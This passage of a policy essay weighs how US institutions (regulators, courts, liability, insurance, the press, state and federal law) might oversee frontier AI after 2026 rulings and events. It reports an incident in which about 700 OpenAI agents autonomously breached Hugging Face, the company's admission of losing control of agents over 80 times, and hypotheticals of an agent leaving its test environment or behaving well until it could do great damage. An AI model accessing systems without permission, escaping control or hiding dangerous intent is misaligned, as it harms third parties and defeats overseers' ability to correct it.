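The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October, has no such independence. It coordinates federal policy on AI, which he now calls "super intelligence". Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman. They report to the president and his chief of staff, and their first report, on AI's risks and the government's role, is due within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 (Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026)). The Force is not meant to be a conventional regulator (Eastern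 Eye's *Trump's AI power move*). Its stated task is to keep America in the lead as well as to protect the public.

According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If he does, the companies would have a large part in writing the standards, and the official supervising them would answer directly to a president who opposes strict rules. This arrangement would risk both capture and political control.

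On 5 November the Justice Department added its own task force to work with Clayton. It is meant to stop foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters from misusing American AI (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). It is therefore aimed more at outsiders than at developers' own failures.

### Who can fire a regulator

For most of the past century, Congress's standard way to protect regulators from presidents was to put several commissioners in charge of an agency and let the president remove them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this for the FTC in 1935. It overturned that decision on 29 June 2026 in Trump v. Slaughter, a case about an FTC commissioner Trump had fired because her service was inconsistent with his priorities.

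The six-to-three majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this keeps officials accountable to the president and the president accountable to the people. The argument is serious because voters cannot remove a commissioner who regulates an industry badly or favors it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, called the decision "grievously wrong", according to TPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

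The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling applies to agencies that use executive power, meaning those that write binding rules for companies, decide cases against them or sue them on the government's behalf. A dedicated AI regulator would do at least one of these, so Congress probably cannot protect its leaders from dismissal.

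| Overseer | Who can remove its leaders |
|---|---|
| FTC | The president, for any reason |
| New federal AI commission | Probably the president, for any reason |
| CAISI | The administration, as before the ruling |
| Federal Reserve governors | The president, but only for good cause |
| Federal judges | Congress, by impeachment |
| State attorneys general | Voters, in most states |

In a separate case on the same day, the Court protected the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition". Congress might be tempted to house AI examiners there, since supporters of an AI regulator already admire its bank examiners. But it is unclear how much the Federal Reserve could change before losing its protection, a question the dissenters raised.

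Independent funding is weak protection against a president who chooses an agency's leader. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress cannot cut off its funding through the annual budget. But in February 2025 its acting head under Trump told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for the time being.

### Who decides what the law means

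The Supreme Court has also given judges more power over regulators. From 1984, judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. In June 2024, the Court told them in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still find an agency's view persuasive, and Congress can explicitly leave a definition to the agency.

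Suppose a new law required developers to report any "loss of control" without defining the phrase, and the regulator decided that it covered an agent that left its test environment without hurting anyone. A developer could sue, and under Loper Bright a judge would decide what the phrase meant without having to defer to the regulator's engineers. This makes it riskier for a regulator to stretch an old law to cover new technology. It also limits a captured regulator, which could not expect judges to accept a reading so narrow that the phrase covered nothing. That limit applies only if somebody with the right to sue challenges the lenient reading.

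Judges who read statutes for themselves do not necessarily protect companies from the government. The Washington judges relied on the broad word "manipulate" when they ruled against Anthropic. If Congress worries about how a future president might use an AI law, its best protection may be to write the law in narrower terms.

### Courts, auditors and newspapers

Federal judges are the hardest overseers for a president to punish. Presidents influence them mainly through appointments, often made years earlier. Trump nominated both judges in the Washington majority, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but the dissenter was also nominated by a Republican president.

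Companies rarely need to win over a judge, because they can keep cases away from judges. A company can settle a strong case secretly, as Character.AI and YouTube did, so that other victims never see the evidence. Florida has restricted this since 1990 by barring court orders that would hide a public hazard. A company can also include a clause in its terms of service that sends disputes to private arbitration. In 2011 the Supreme Court let companies use these clauses to rule out class actions too. Arbitration would weaken lawsuits by a chatbot's users much more than lawsuits by strangers or state attorneys general, who never accepted the terms.

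Immunity is the bigger threat. After dozens of American cities sued gun makers, Congress passed a law in 2005 that blocks most lawsuits against them over crimes committed with their guns. AI developers could lobby Congress for similar protection, perhaps as part of a compromise that also created a regulator.

The weakness of private auditors is easier to see, since developers usually choose and pay them. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, so a strict audit put more than the audit fee at risk. Banning auditors from selling other services to the same client would remove part of that pressure, but it would not protect them from political control. A president who can fire the official who licenses auditors can have a troublesome auditor's licence reviewed, although the auditor can challenge each such step in court.

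Newspapers answer to owners and advertisers. Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and owns The Washington Post, stopped the paper from endorsing a candidate shortly before the 2024 presidential election. Amazon has government contracts and a stake in Anthropic, so an owner like Bezos has reasons to avoid offending either a president or an AI company. Some publishers also sell AI developers access to their archives. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, and Vox Media signed such deals with OpenAI in May 2024.

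So far these deals have not obviously bought silence, though nobody can count the stories that editors dropped. Vox had reported on OpenAI's exit agreements earlier that month, and in 2026 the Journal revealed how long OpenAI took to tell Hugging Face about the breach. The New York Times, which competes with the Journal for stories, has the opposite interest because it is suing OpenAI over copyright. No single owner or advertiser can stop every newspaper from publishing, so the press is better protected from capture than an auditor with one client.

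### Laws for a president one does not trust

againstr proposes a useful test for any AI law, which is whether it would work the same way if the current administration and its opponents changed places. Most proposals for a strong regulator do badly. A Democrat who wants an agency able to block models should imagine Trump's appointees using it against Anthropic, and a Republican should imagine a future Democratic president using it against xAI.

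Congress can still set rules for how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to block a model, three members from the president's party could not block a disfavoured company's model on their own. But the president could fire the other two members and nominate no replacements, and the remaining three could not block any model.

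The default rule then matters as much as it does when a regulator misses a review deadline. If developers need the commission's approval to release a model, the industry would press the president to fill the seats. Requiring approval therefore protects better against a president who wants to abandon oversight, but it gives more leverage to one who wants to use oversight against particular companies, and no voting rule removes that tradeoff.

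Another safeguard is to make the government justify its orders quickly. The June suspension lasted less than three weeks, so a single 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could have covered all of it. The bill's quick hearing would matter more than the expiry date, because Anthropic could have asked to see the evidence while the order was in force. Anthropic's draft, which requires the government to go to court before it acts, would have protected the company better in June, but in a real emergency it would leave a dangerous model running during the court proceedings.

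Some duties can work without a cooperative president. Congress could require inspectors' findings to go automatically to its committees and to state attorneys general, and whistleblowers could go to court if the Labor Department stalled. Asterisk, which favours spreading power this way, concedes that it would also slow down an administration with good policies, and that some states will write bad laws. It considers erring in this direction safer while AI is new. That judgment is easier to accept for errors a country can correct later than for a disaster that a faster and more powerful regulator would have prevented.

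## Third dispute: whether very large harms can be left to penalties afterwards

Penalties after the event have two limits. A company can't pay more than it owns, however large the judgment, and some harms can't be repaired with money. Neither limit matters much in most current lawsuits. Both could matter if a frontier model helped someone start a pandemic or shut down a country's banks. Supporters of a dedicated regulator base much of their case on the risk of disasters of that size.

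### What developers own and what a disaster might cost

Anthropic is the easiest developer to examine because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Its prospectus, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, listed $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June. The share sale and related private deals then raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

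Insurance adds little to these sums. Insurance Journal (2025) cited a report that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source said the true figure was significantly lower. Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

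The table compares such figures with published estimates of very large losses. OpenAI's valuation comes from Fortune (2026), and the cyberattack estimate comes from Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market. The $100 billion catastrophe estimate comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

| Billions of dollars | Money to pay with | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|
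| 0.3 or less | OpenAI's reported insurance for AI risks, October 2025 | |
| 20 | Most cover one company could buy, by Trout's estimate | |
| 100 | | Direct damage in an AI catastrophe, in Trout and colleagues' example |
| 132 | Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, June 2026 | |
| 852 | OpenAI's last valuation, as of June 2026 | |
| 1,100 | | US losses from a cyberattack on a major payments system |
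| 1,300 | Anthropic's market value, 19 November 2026 | |
| 3,500 | | World losses from the same cyberattack |
| 13,600 | | World losses from a pandemic, in another scenario from Lloyd's |

The damage figures are much less reliable than the company figures. Both Lloyd's scenarios are hypothetical, and neither is about AI. Lloyd's acknowledges that the cost and likelihood of a global cyberattack are hard to model because there are few precedents. Indirect losses are even harder to estimate because they depend on how insurers and governments react, which nobody can know beforehand. Trout and colleagues think $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if insurers panicked and withdrew their cover, as they did with terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001.

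A court would also award much less than the economy lost. American courts usually refuse damages for purely financial losses, so a shop that lost a month's sales because card payments had stopped would probably recover nothing from the developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability because they consider an "enormous" bill unfair. A developer might therefore survive a trillion-dollar disaster because it never had to pay for most of it, and so would have less reason to prevent one.

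Victims could not rely on Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation for compensation either. If its model caused a disaster, customers would leave, governments might switch the model off, and the share price would collapse. The company has also agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. In a bankruptcy, the cloud providers would have claims alongside the victims.

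Liability can deter a developer, however, even if it couldn't compensate every victim. Anthropic's owners have a strong reason to avoid bankruptcy because they could lose the company's whole $1.3 trillion value, even if victims recovered only a small part of it. When Trout examined the industry in 2025, Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, and he thought that a $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt most AI start-ups. The same liability would now take less than a sixth of the cash and investments that Anthropic held in June. The richest developers are judgment-proof only against disasters of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Smaller developers are judgment-proof against much smaller disasters, and some publish their models' weights, which they can't take back.

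### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose the hypothetical companies in Shavell's model each have assets of $100 billion and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit if they cause harm. Liability then costs society an average of $3.06 billion per company, compared with $2.84 billion under a regulator that can see how dangerous each company is. Even if a lawsuit were certain, liability would still cost $3.00 billion.

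That gap is modest because the dangerous company can do only $200 billion of harm, twice its assets. If it could do $2 trillion, the ideal spending on care would rise to ln 200, or $5.30 billion. A company with $100 billion in assets would still expect to lose at most $90 billion, so it would still spend only $2.20 billion.

| The company's assets | Spending on care | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society |
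|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 2.20 | 1.1% | 24.4 |
| $400 billion | 3.58 | 0.28% | 9.1 |
| $1.3 trillion | 4.76 | 0.09% | 6.5 |
| Ideal care, at any level of assets | 5.30 | 0.05% | 6.3 |

*One company that could do $2 trillion of harm, with a 90% chance of a lawsuit. Spending and costs are in billions of dollars.*

A company worth $1.3 trillion takes nearly ideal care, so liability may work better for today's largest developers than critics of the courts assume. But this requires the company to understand the danger, to expect that a disaster would cost its owners everything, and to stay rich. The Paypers reports that investors' estimates of a fair price for Anthropic ranged from $2 trillion in early October to as little as $1.1 trillion about a month later. The value of a developer losing to its rivals could fall much further, and it would then have little left to lose by rushing out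 a dangerous model.

A developer may also expect the government to bail it out, which would give it less reason to be careful. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments. If one of them faced bankruptcy, its customers would ask the government to keep it running.

Some harms are too large for penalties afterwards to work. The US Department of Transportation has recently valued preventing one death at about $13 million when weighing the cost of safety rules. At that rate, damages for 100,000 deaths would equal Anthropic's entire market value, and paying them would not bring anyone back. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If the worst of those risks came true, there would be no court left to award damages and nobody left to collect them, so the threat of damages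 can't reduce that risk. Experts disagree sharply about how likely it is.

### How nuclear power combines a licence, a cap and a pool

The United States has faced a similar problem with nuclear power since the 1950s. A power company can't run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which checks the design and inspects the plant. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 also capped what reactor owners would have to pay, because investors were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could ruin them. According to *Senate Report 109-99*, owners must in return give up most of their legal defences after a severe accident, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

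The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how the money comes in layers:

- The owner buys $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site.
- If damage exceeds that, every owner in the country contributes, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors. This layer contains about $15 billion.
- If that isn't enough, each owner can owe up to 5% more, which brings the total to just over $16 billion.
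- Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more.

Because each owner helps pay for the others' accidents, each has reason to care how the others run their plants. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees, in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, credited its peer pressure with improving safety and thought it worked partly because the federal regulator backed it. Insurers have paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island, well within the first layer. But we can't tell from the rarity of accidents how much of the safety comes from licences, shared liability or luck.

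Economists have mostly studied the cost of the cap, which works as a subsidy because owners don't have to insure against damage above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. The highest estimate is almost forty times the lowest because they all depend on the chance of a disaster that the United States has never had. An insurer pricing an AI catastrophe would have even less evidence to use.

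Removing the cap would not solve the problem. Japanese law made reactor owners liable without limit, whether or not they were at fault. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the plant's owner, Tepco, couldn't pay, and the government took control of the company in 2012. By 2016 the government put the total cost at about $190 billion, more than ten times what Price–Anderson would provide. Japan also had a licensing agency, but an independent commission reported to its parliament that the industry had captured the regulators. Fukushima is evidence against relying on liability for the largest accidents, but it doesn't show that licensing is enough.

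Copying the nuclear pool for AI would be difficult because it would have so few members. If five developers shared the $1.1 trillion that Lloyd's thinks an attack on payment systems could cost the United States, each would owe $220 billion. A smaller pool, like the mutual insurer that Trout favours, would not cover the worst cases, and Trout and colleagues expect those to need government money as well.

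### How fast each institution moves

Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks eight times as long after a year. Longer tasks don't make a model proportionately more dangerous, but at this pace an institution may be responding to a technology that developers have already replaced.

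| Response | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| News story | The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's delay in warning Hugging Face, July 2026 | Ten days at most after OpenAI's admission |
| Official inquiry | California investigated the July 2026 breach and sued in November | Four months |
| Lawsuit that settled early | Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, October 2024 to January 2026 | 15 months |
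| Lawsuits fought to the end | Claims over Three Mile Island, 1979 to 2003 | 24 years |
| New law | The EU's AI Act, from its proposal in April 2021 to the first power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026 | More than five years |

The press is the quickest but has the least power. The comparison between courts and legislatures is less simple than the table suggests, because the threat of a long lawsuit can make a company careful now, while a law protects nobody until Congress passes it. The threat is weaker when the judgment is further off, since an executive who expects one in 24 years will probably have left the company by then.

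Governments can move quickly when they already have the legal power. The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026 required no new rule, because the administration used its existing export controls. An agency with an inspection team and the power to block a release could act within weeks, but creating that agency might take as long as writing any other law. This is an argument for setting up the agency early, even if Congress leaves many of the detailed rules until later.

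### Rules for the wrong danger

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments have usually been bad at predicting how a technology will develop, and that early rules are hard to undo. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress required copy protection in digital audio recorders to control home copying of music. People soon began copying music on personal computers, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act didn't cover a popular portable MP3 player. The EU nearly made a similar mistake with its AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had made the gap clear.

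Winter and Bullock also think that excessive regulation made nuclear plants too expensive and left people breathing smoke from other fuels, which they estimate has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. The figure is open to dispute, since cheap gas and badly managed construction also held nuclear power back, but nuclear licensing clearly caused harm that a count of accidents would not include.

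Supporters of early rules often answer that a country can repeal a bad law but can't undo a catastrophe. Winter and Bullock don't think this settles the matter, because a powerful AI system might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and authoritarian states would continue their research whatever democracies did. These are good arguments against banning AI development, but weaker ones against a 30-day review of a new model, which would delay the benefits only slightly.

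Winter and Bullock want governments to start hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers now. They think this work takes years, and that a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will be too late. They would accept almost any financial cost to do it, but want to avoid rules that slow companies down. They therefore disagree with supporters of a dedicated regulator mostly about when it should start using its powers.

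### Damages for near misses

Weil's proposal to raise the damages in smaller cases would deter disasters without anyone having to decide in advance which danger to guard against. Suppose the failures behind the invented $2 trillion disaster also cause small accidents that each do $10 million of harm and are 100 times as likely. If the court charged $20 billion for each small accident, a company with $100 billion in assets would spend $5.24 billion on care instead of $2.20 billion. The total cost to society would fall from $24.4 billion to $6.3 billion, almost the ideal. The company could afford the scheme because, with that much care, it would have only about a 5% chance of a small accident.

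A court would also know more than a regulator writing rules in advance, because it could examine an actual failure. It would be much less likely to focus on the wrong danger.

The obstacle is that the $20 billion award in this example is 2,000 times the harm, far above the Supreme Court's rough limit of ten times for punitive damages. If the court could charge only $100 million per accident, the total cost to society would still be about $22.5 billion. A legislature could instead set large civil penalties, which judges review under a different test, though the Constitution forbids excessive fines too. It would need such penalties anyway for near-disasters that hurt nobody, because tort law gives no one a claim over them.

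The scheme also depends on someone noticing near misses. It has none to penalise if a developer doesn't report them, or if the first serious failure is the disaster itself. The worst case would be a model that behaved well until it had the chance to do great damage, because its record would be clean.

The Hugging Face breach was a near miss that the public did hear about. California's civil penalties for it could come to as little as $400,000, one fifty-thousandth of the award that changed the company's behaviour in the example.

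## How the institutions help or weaken one another when combined

Near misses deter a developer from taking risks only if somebody reports them and somebody else can act on the report. Most oversight depends on such cooperation. A judge may need evidence that an inspector or a reporter found, and an inspector may need a judge to enforce an order. Institutions can therefore strengthen one another, but a law that creates one can also stop another from acting.

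### How one institution feeds another

A regulator's rule helps injured people sue, because a company that broke the rule will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care. Plaintiffs can also use an agency's files. If a developer told an investigator that it lost control of a model, they can usually quote the statement in court, because American judges let plaintiffs use a company's own words against it. Lawsuits help reporters, who can read complaints and trial exhibits unless a judge seals them. A news story can then lead an agency to open an inquiry.

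The Firestone tyre scandal shows how institutions can both weaken and help one another. In the 1990s lawyers sued the company repeatedly over tyres that came apart on Ford Explorers. Many cases ended in secret settlements, and some lawyers didn't alert the federal road safety regulator because they feared it would clear the tyres and damage their cases. In February 2000 a Houston television station reported on the crashes, and viewers began complaining to the regulator. It opened an investigation in May, and Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres in August. Congress then required manufacturers to tell the regulator about death and injury claims, so that it would learn about a pattern of lawsuits directly.

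### The Hugging Face breach, link by link

Several institutions have already dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI voluntarily gave its agents' transcripts to METR and Redwood Research, which reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. On 29 September a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that roughly 700 agents took part. That allegation probably came from the METR and Redwood investigation, which OpenAI had requested.

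LASST, the nonprofit suing OpenAI over its agents' breach of Hugging Face, could not rely on California's frontier AI law because the breach fell below the law's threshold. It argues instead that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing someone's system without permission. OpenAI might reply that its agents acted on their own, but Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that a California law in force since January rules out that defence for anyone who developed or used the AI.

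That law does not make OpenAI liable. LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and OpenAI's staff did not discover what the agents had done until 20 July. But LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards, Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST also has to show that the breach hurt it. It claims it had to divert resources from its normal work to explain the incident to regulators and the public, but a judge may not accept that as a reason to sue. Hugging Face would have a much clearer claim. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

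Government investigations were moving at the same time. California subpoenaed OpenAI a day after reports that the FTC's investigation was likely to escalate, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. LASST's suit caused neither investigation, since both had begun earlier. But California's questions led OpenAI to admit that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and the state put the admission in its public complaint of 16 November. Reporters published it, and LASST or a later plaintiff can now cite it. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats' plans for the new session of Congress include investigating how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

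California's attorney general sued OpenAI even though the state had a financial reason to leave the industry alone. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026. About half was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a projected budget deficit into a surplus.

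These events began when two companies chose to publish what they knew. They have produced a lot of information but no binding order against OpenAI. OpenAI's cooperation with outside investigators later helped the people suing it, so the next developer may decide to withhold its transcripts.

### Keeping reports secret

American air accident investigators face a similar problem, because airlines and manufacturers may say less if they expect a lawsuit. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes reports on what it thinks caused a crash, but federal law keeps those reports out of trials for damages. Plaintiffs can use the facts that investigators gathered, though they have to prove the cause themselves.

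California's frontier AI law exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public records law, which protects companies but keeps the reports from reporters and the public. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that leaves out the companies' names. There are so few developers that the summary will either reveal who was involved or be too vague to act on.

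A federal AI law could follow the aviation model more closely. Officials could publish the main facts of each incident once the developer had fixed the weakness, and judges could keep the developer's own report out of damages cases. Plaintiffs could still get the underlying records through discovery. This would protect companies less than full secrecy, and some might report less as a result, but other institutions would have information they could use.

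### Whether following the rules should end a lawsuit

A compliance defence gives companies a reason to meet a standard, which matters most when the standard is voluntary. It also protects a company from a jury that later disagrees with the regulator. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law rejects "blanket safe harbors" and would keep developers accountable for severe harms. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the blueprint does not settle whether meeting the federal rules would protect a developer in court or only count as evidence of care.

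American law treats lawsuits over FDA-approved medical devices and drugs differently. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally can't bring state-law claims over the design or labelling of a device that has passed the FDA's full review, because a 1976 statute displaces state requirements that differ from the agency's. A year later it let Diana Levine, a musician who had lost part of her arm after an injection, keep a $6.7 million award against the drug's manufacturer, although the FDA had approved the warning label. Congress had passed no similar clause for drugs, and the Court thought lawsuits could uncover dangers the agency had missed.

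The depth of a regulator's review matters in deciding whether approval should protect a company from lawsuits. In the 2008 case, the Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each full review. In an earlier case, the Court had not given the same protection to makers of devices that reached the market through a shorter review, which took about 20 hours. A 30-day review of a frontier model might test whether it helps people build weapons but not whether it encourages users to stop taking their medicine. Passing such a review would be a poor reason to dismiss a lawsuit like the one Bowen Wan's parents have brought.

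Legislators can also choose a weaker defence. The dangerous company in the earlier invented example could do $200 billion of harm, has $400 billion in assets and already meets a regulator's standard of $0.69 billion of care. After an accident, it has a 50% chance of having to pay. Suppose proof of compliance would cut this to 40% if it counted only as evidence, and to 20% if the court presumed the company had been careful.

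| Effect of meeting the standard | Chance of having to pay | Spending on care | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.30 | 4.30 |
| Evidence of care | 40% | 2.08 | 4.58 |
| Presumption of care | 20% | 1.39 | 6.39 |
| Immunity | 0% | 0.69 | 10.69 |

*One company that could do $200 billion of harm. Spending and costs are in billions of dollars.*

Counting compliance as evidence raises the total only slightly here, while immunity more than doubles it. This result depends on the regulator's standard being too low. Immunity would do no harm if the regulator required the ideal level of care, but the regulator would have to know what that level is.

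Immunity is even riskier when it comes from an auditor the company pays. Bullock argues that under Illinois's audit law, only the uncertain prospect of a later lawsuit discourages developers from hiring a lenient auditor. If the auditor's certificate also protected them from lawsuits, developers would have every reason to look for the most lenient one.

### Four positions on state law

Preemption could take state enforcers out of the chain altogether. The table compares four positions on how far that should go.

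| Position | State frontier safety laws | What else states keep | Lawsuits for damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Displaced once a federal framework is in place | Youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, AI education | Kept for severe harms, though their scope is undefined |
| Great American AI Act draft | Displaced for three years | Generally applicable laws and some rules on activities after release | Probably kept under ordinary tort law |
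| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Displaced only where a strong federal law does the same job | Everything else | Kept, with no protection for compliance |
| December 2025 executive order | In force unless a court or Congress removes them | All their laws, though some states may hesitate to use them | Unaffected |

OpenAI proposes what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws, strengthen it, and then bar states from regulating "the same frontier safety risks". The Institute for Security and Technology expects years of litigation over what that phrase covers. It also warns that Congress can displace state law on the day a statute takes effect, while CAISI would need much longer to develop its tests. If the tests took two years, developers would be under neither set of rules during that time. Congress could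 avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal system was working.

The Great American AI Act draft, which led to the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, June 2026). Development included training a model, setting its training objectives and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. Bullock calls the draft's federal rules the best anyone had introduced, but thinks the preemption clause would make the whole bill do more harm than good.

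He reasons that courts would probably look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which states may not do. By the same reasoning, a state law about children using chatbots might be struck down if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child abuse images, and the federal rules would not replace that ban.

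He worries more about blocking laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when models will be more capable. He would accept federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting that displaced only state rules on the same subjects. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came closer to that, and Lori Trahan's November revision would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one.

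ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* sets the strictest conditions for a federal law to displace state laws. The federal law would need mandatory standards that the government enforces, tests before release, independent checks and a fair procedure for stopping a dangerous model. Even then, it could displace only state rules that do the same job, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. Meeting the federal rules would give a developer no immunity or presumption of care. These conditions protect the chain best, but they do little for a company that wants a single rulebook. They are also more useful to Congress than to courts, because judges could not easily decide whether a federal law was strong enough to qualify.

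Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, did not displace any state law, because a president can't repeal state law by order. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is challenging state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose some federal broadband money. The order also told officials to draft a national law that would spare state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's would be invalid where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

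Federal pressure may have weakened or stopped some state AI laws without a court victory. Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination with a weaker one in May, after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any judge had ruled. But Colorado's governor had doubted the law when he signed it, and the state had already postponed it once. In Utah, the White House called a Republican's frontier AI bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but later died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Illinois still passed its frontier law that year. The order seems to have discouraged some states but not stopped the most determined ones.

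### The case for one rulebook

Companies have a real argument for preemption. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a December panel that some state online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. He also warned that inconsistent rules would hurt small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

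This case is much stronger for companies that sell AI products than for frontier developers. Few of the 131 laws concern catastrophic risk, and the three states with frontier laws have largely copied one another. A developer that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to file similar reports in three states. On the same panel, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would leave little for states to add. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objected most to a three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety with the states.

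### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's strategy, "radical optionality," would start building oversight before Congress settles these arguments. They think AI might, within ten years, change society as much as the industrial revolution did, so they would spend freely on preparing for it while holding back from heavy rules.

Developers would report safety tests and security measures to a federal office, publish whatever would not help an attacker or a competitor, and let auditors check their plans. Congress would fund CAISI permanently, protect whistleblowers and create a reserve of outside experts for emergencies. Winter and Bullock expect the burden to be light. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

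Some proposals call for rules that can change quickly. Some rules could take effect only after a specified event, and an agency would define "frontier model" so that it could update the definition as the technology changed. California's failed SB 1047 of 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on an earlier one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

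Winter and Bullock would also delay preemption until Congress decided what should replace the state laws. They call the burden of conflicting state rules on frontier developers "almost purely hypothetical". A broad ban on state laws would be hard to undo, since Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023.

That figure supports the best objection from people who want a dedicated regulator now, which is that a Congress that passes so few laws may not pass another in time when the danger becomes clear. In June 2026 officials decided that Fable 5 was dangerous and had only export controls to use against it. A power that takes effect after a specified event would avoid the delay, but Congress would have to describe the event in advance, and Winter and Bullock think governments are bad at predicting technology. Bullock's July essay goes further than the strategy's name suggests and calls for a federal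 law soon, with stronger powers than the draft Great American AI Act contained, partly so that a more willing administration could use them later.

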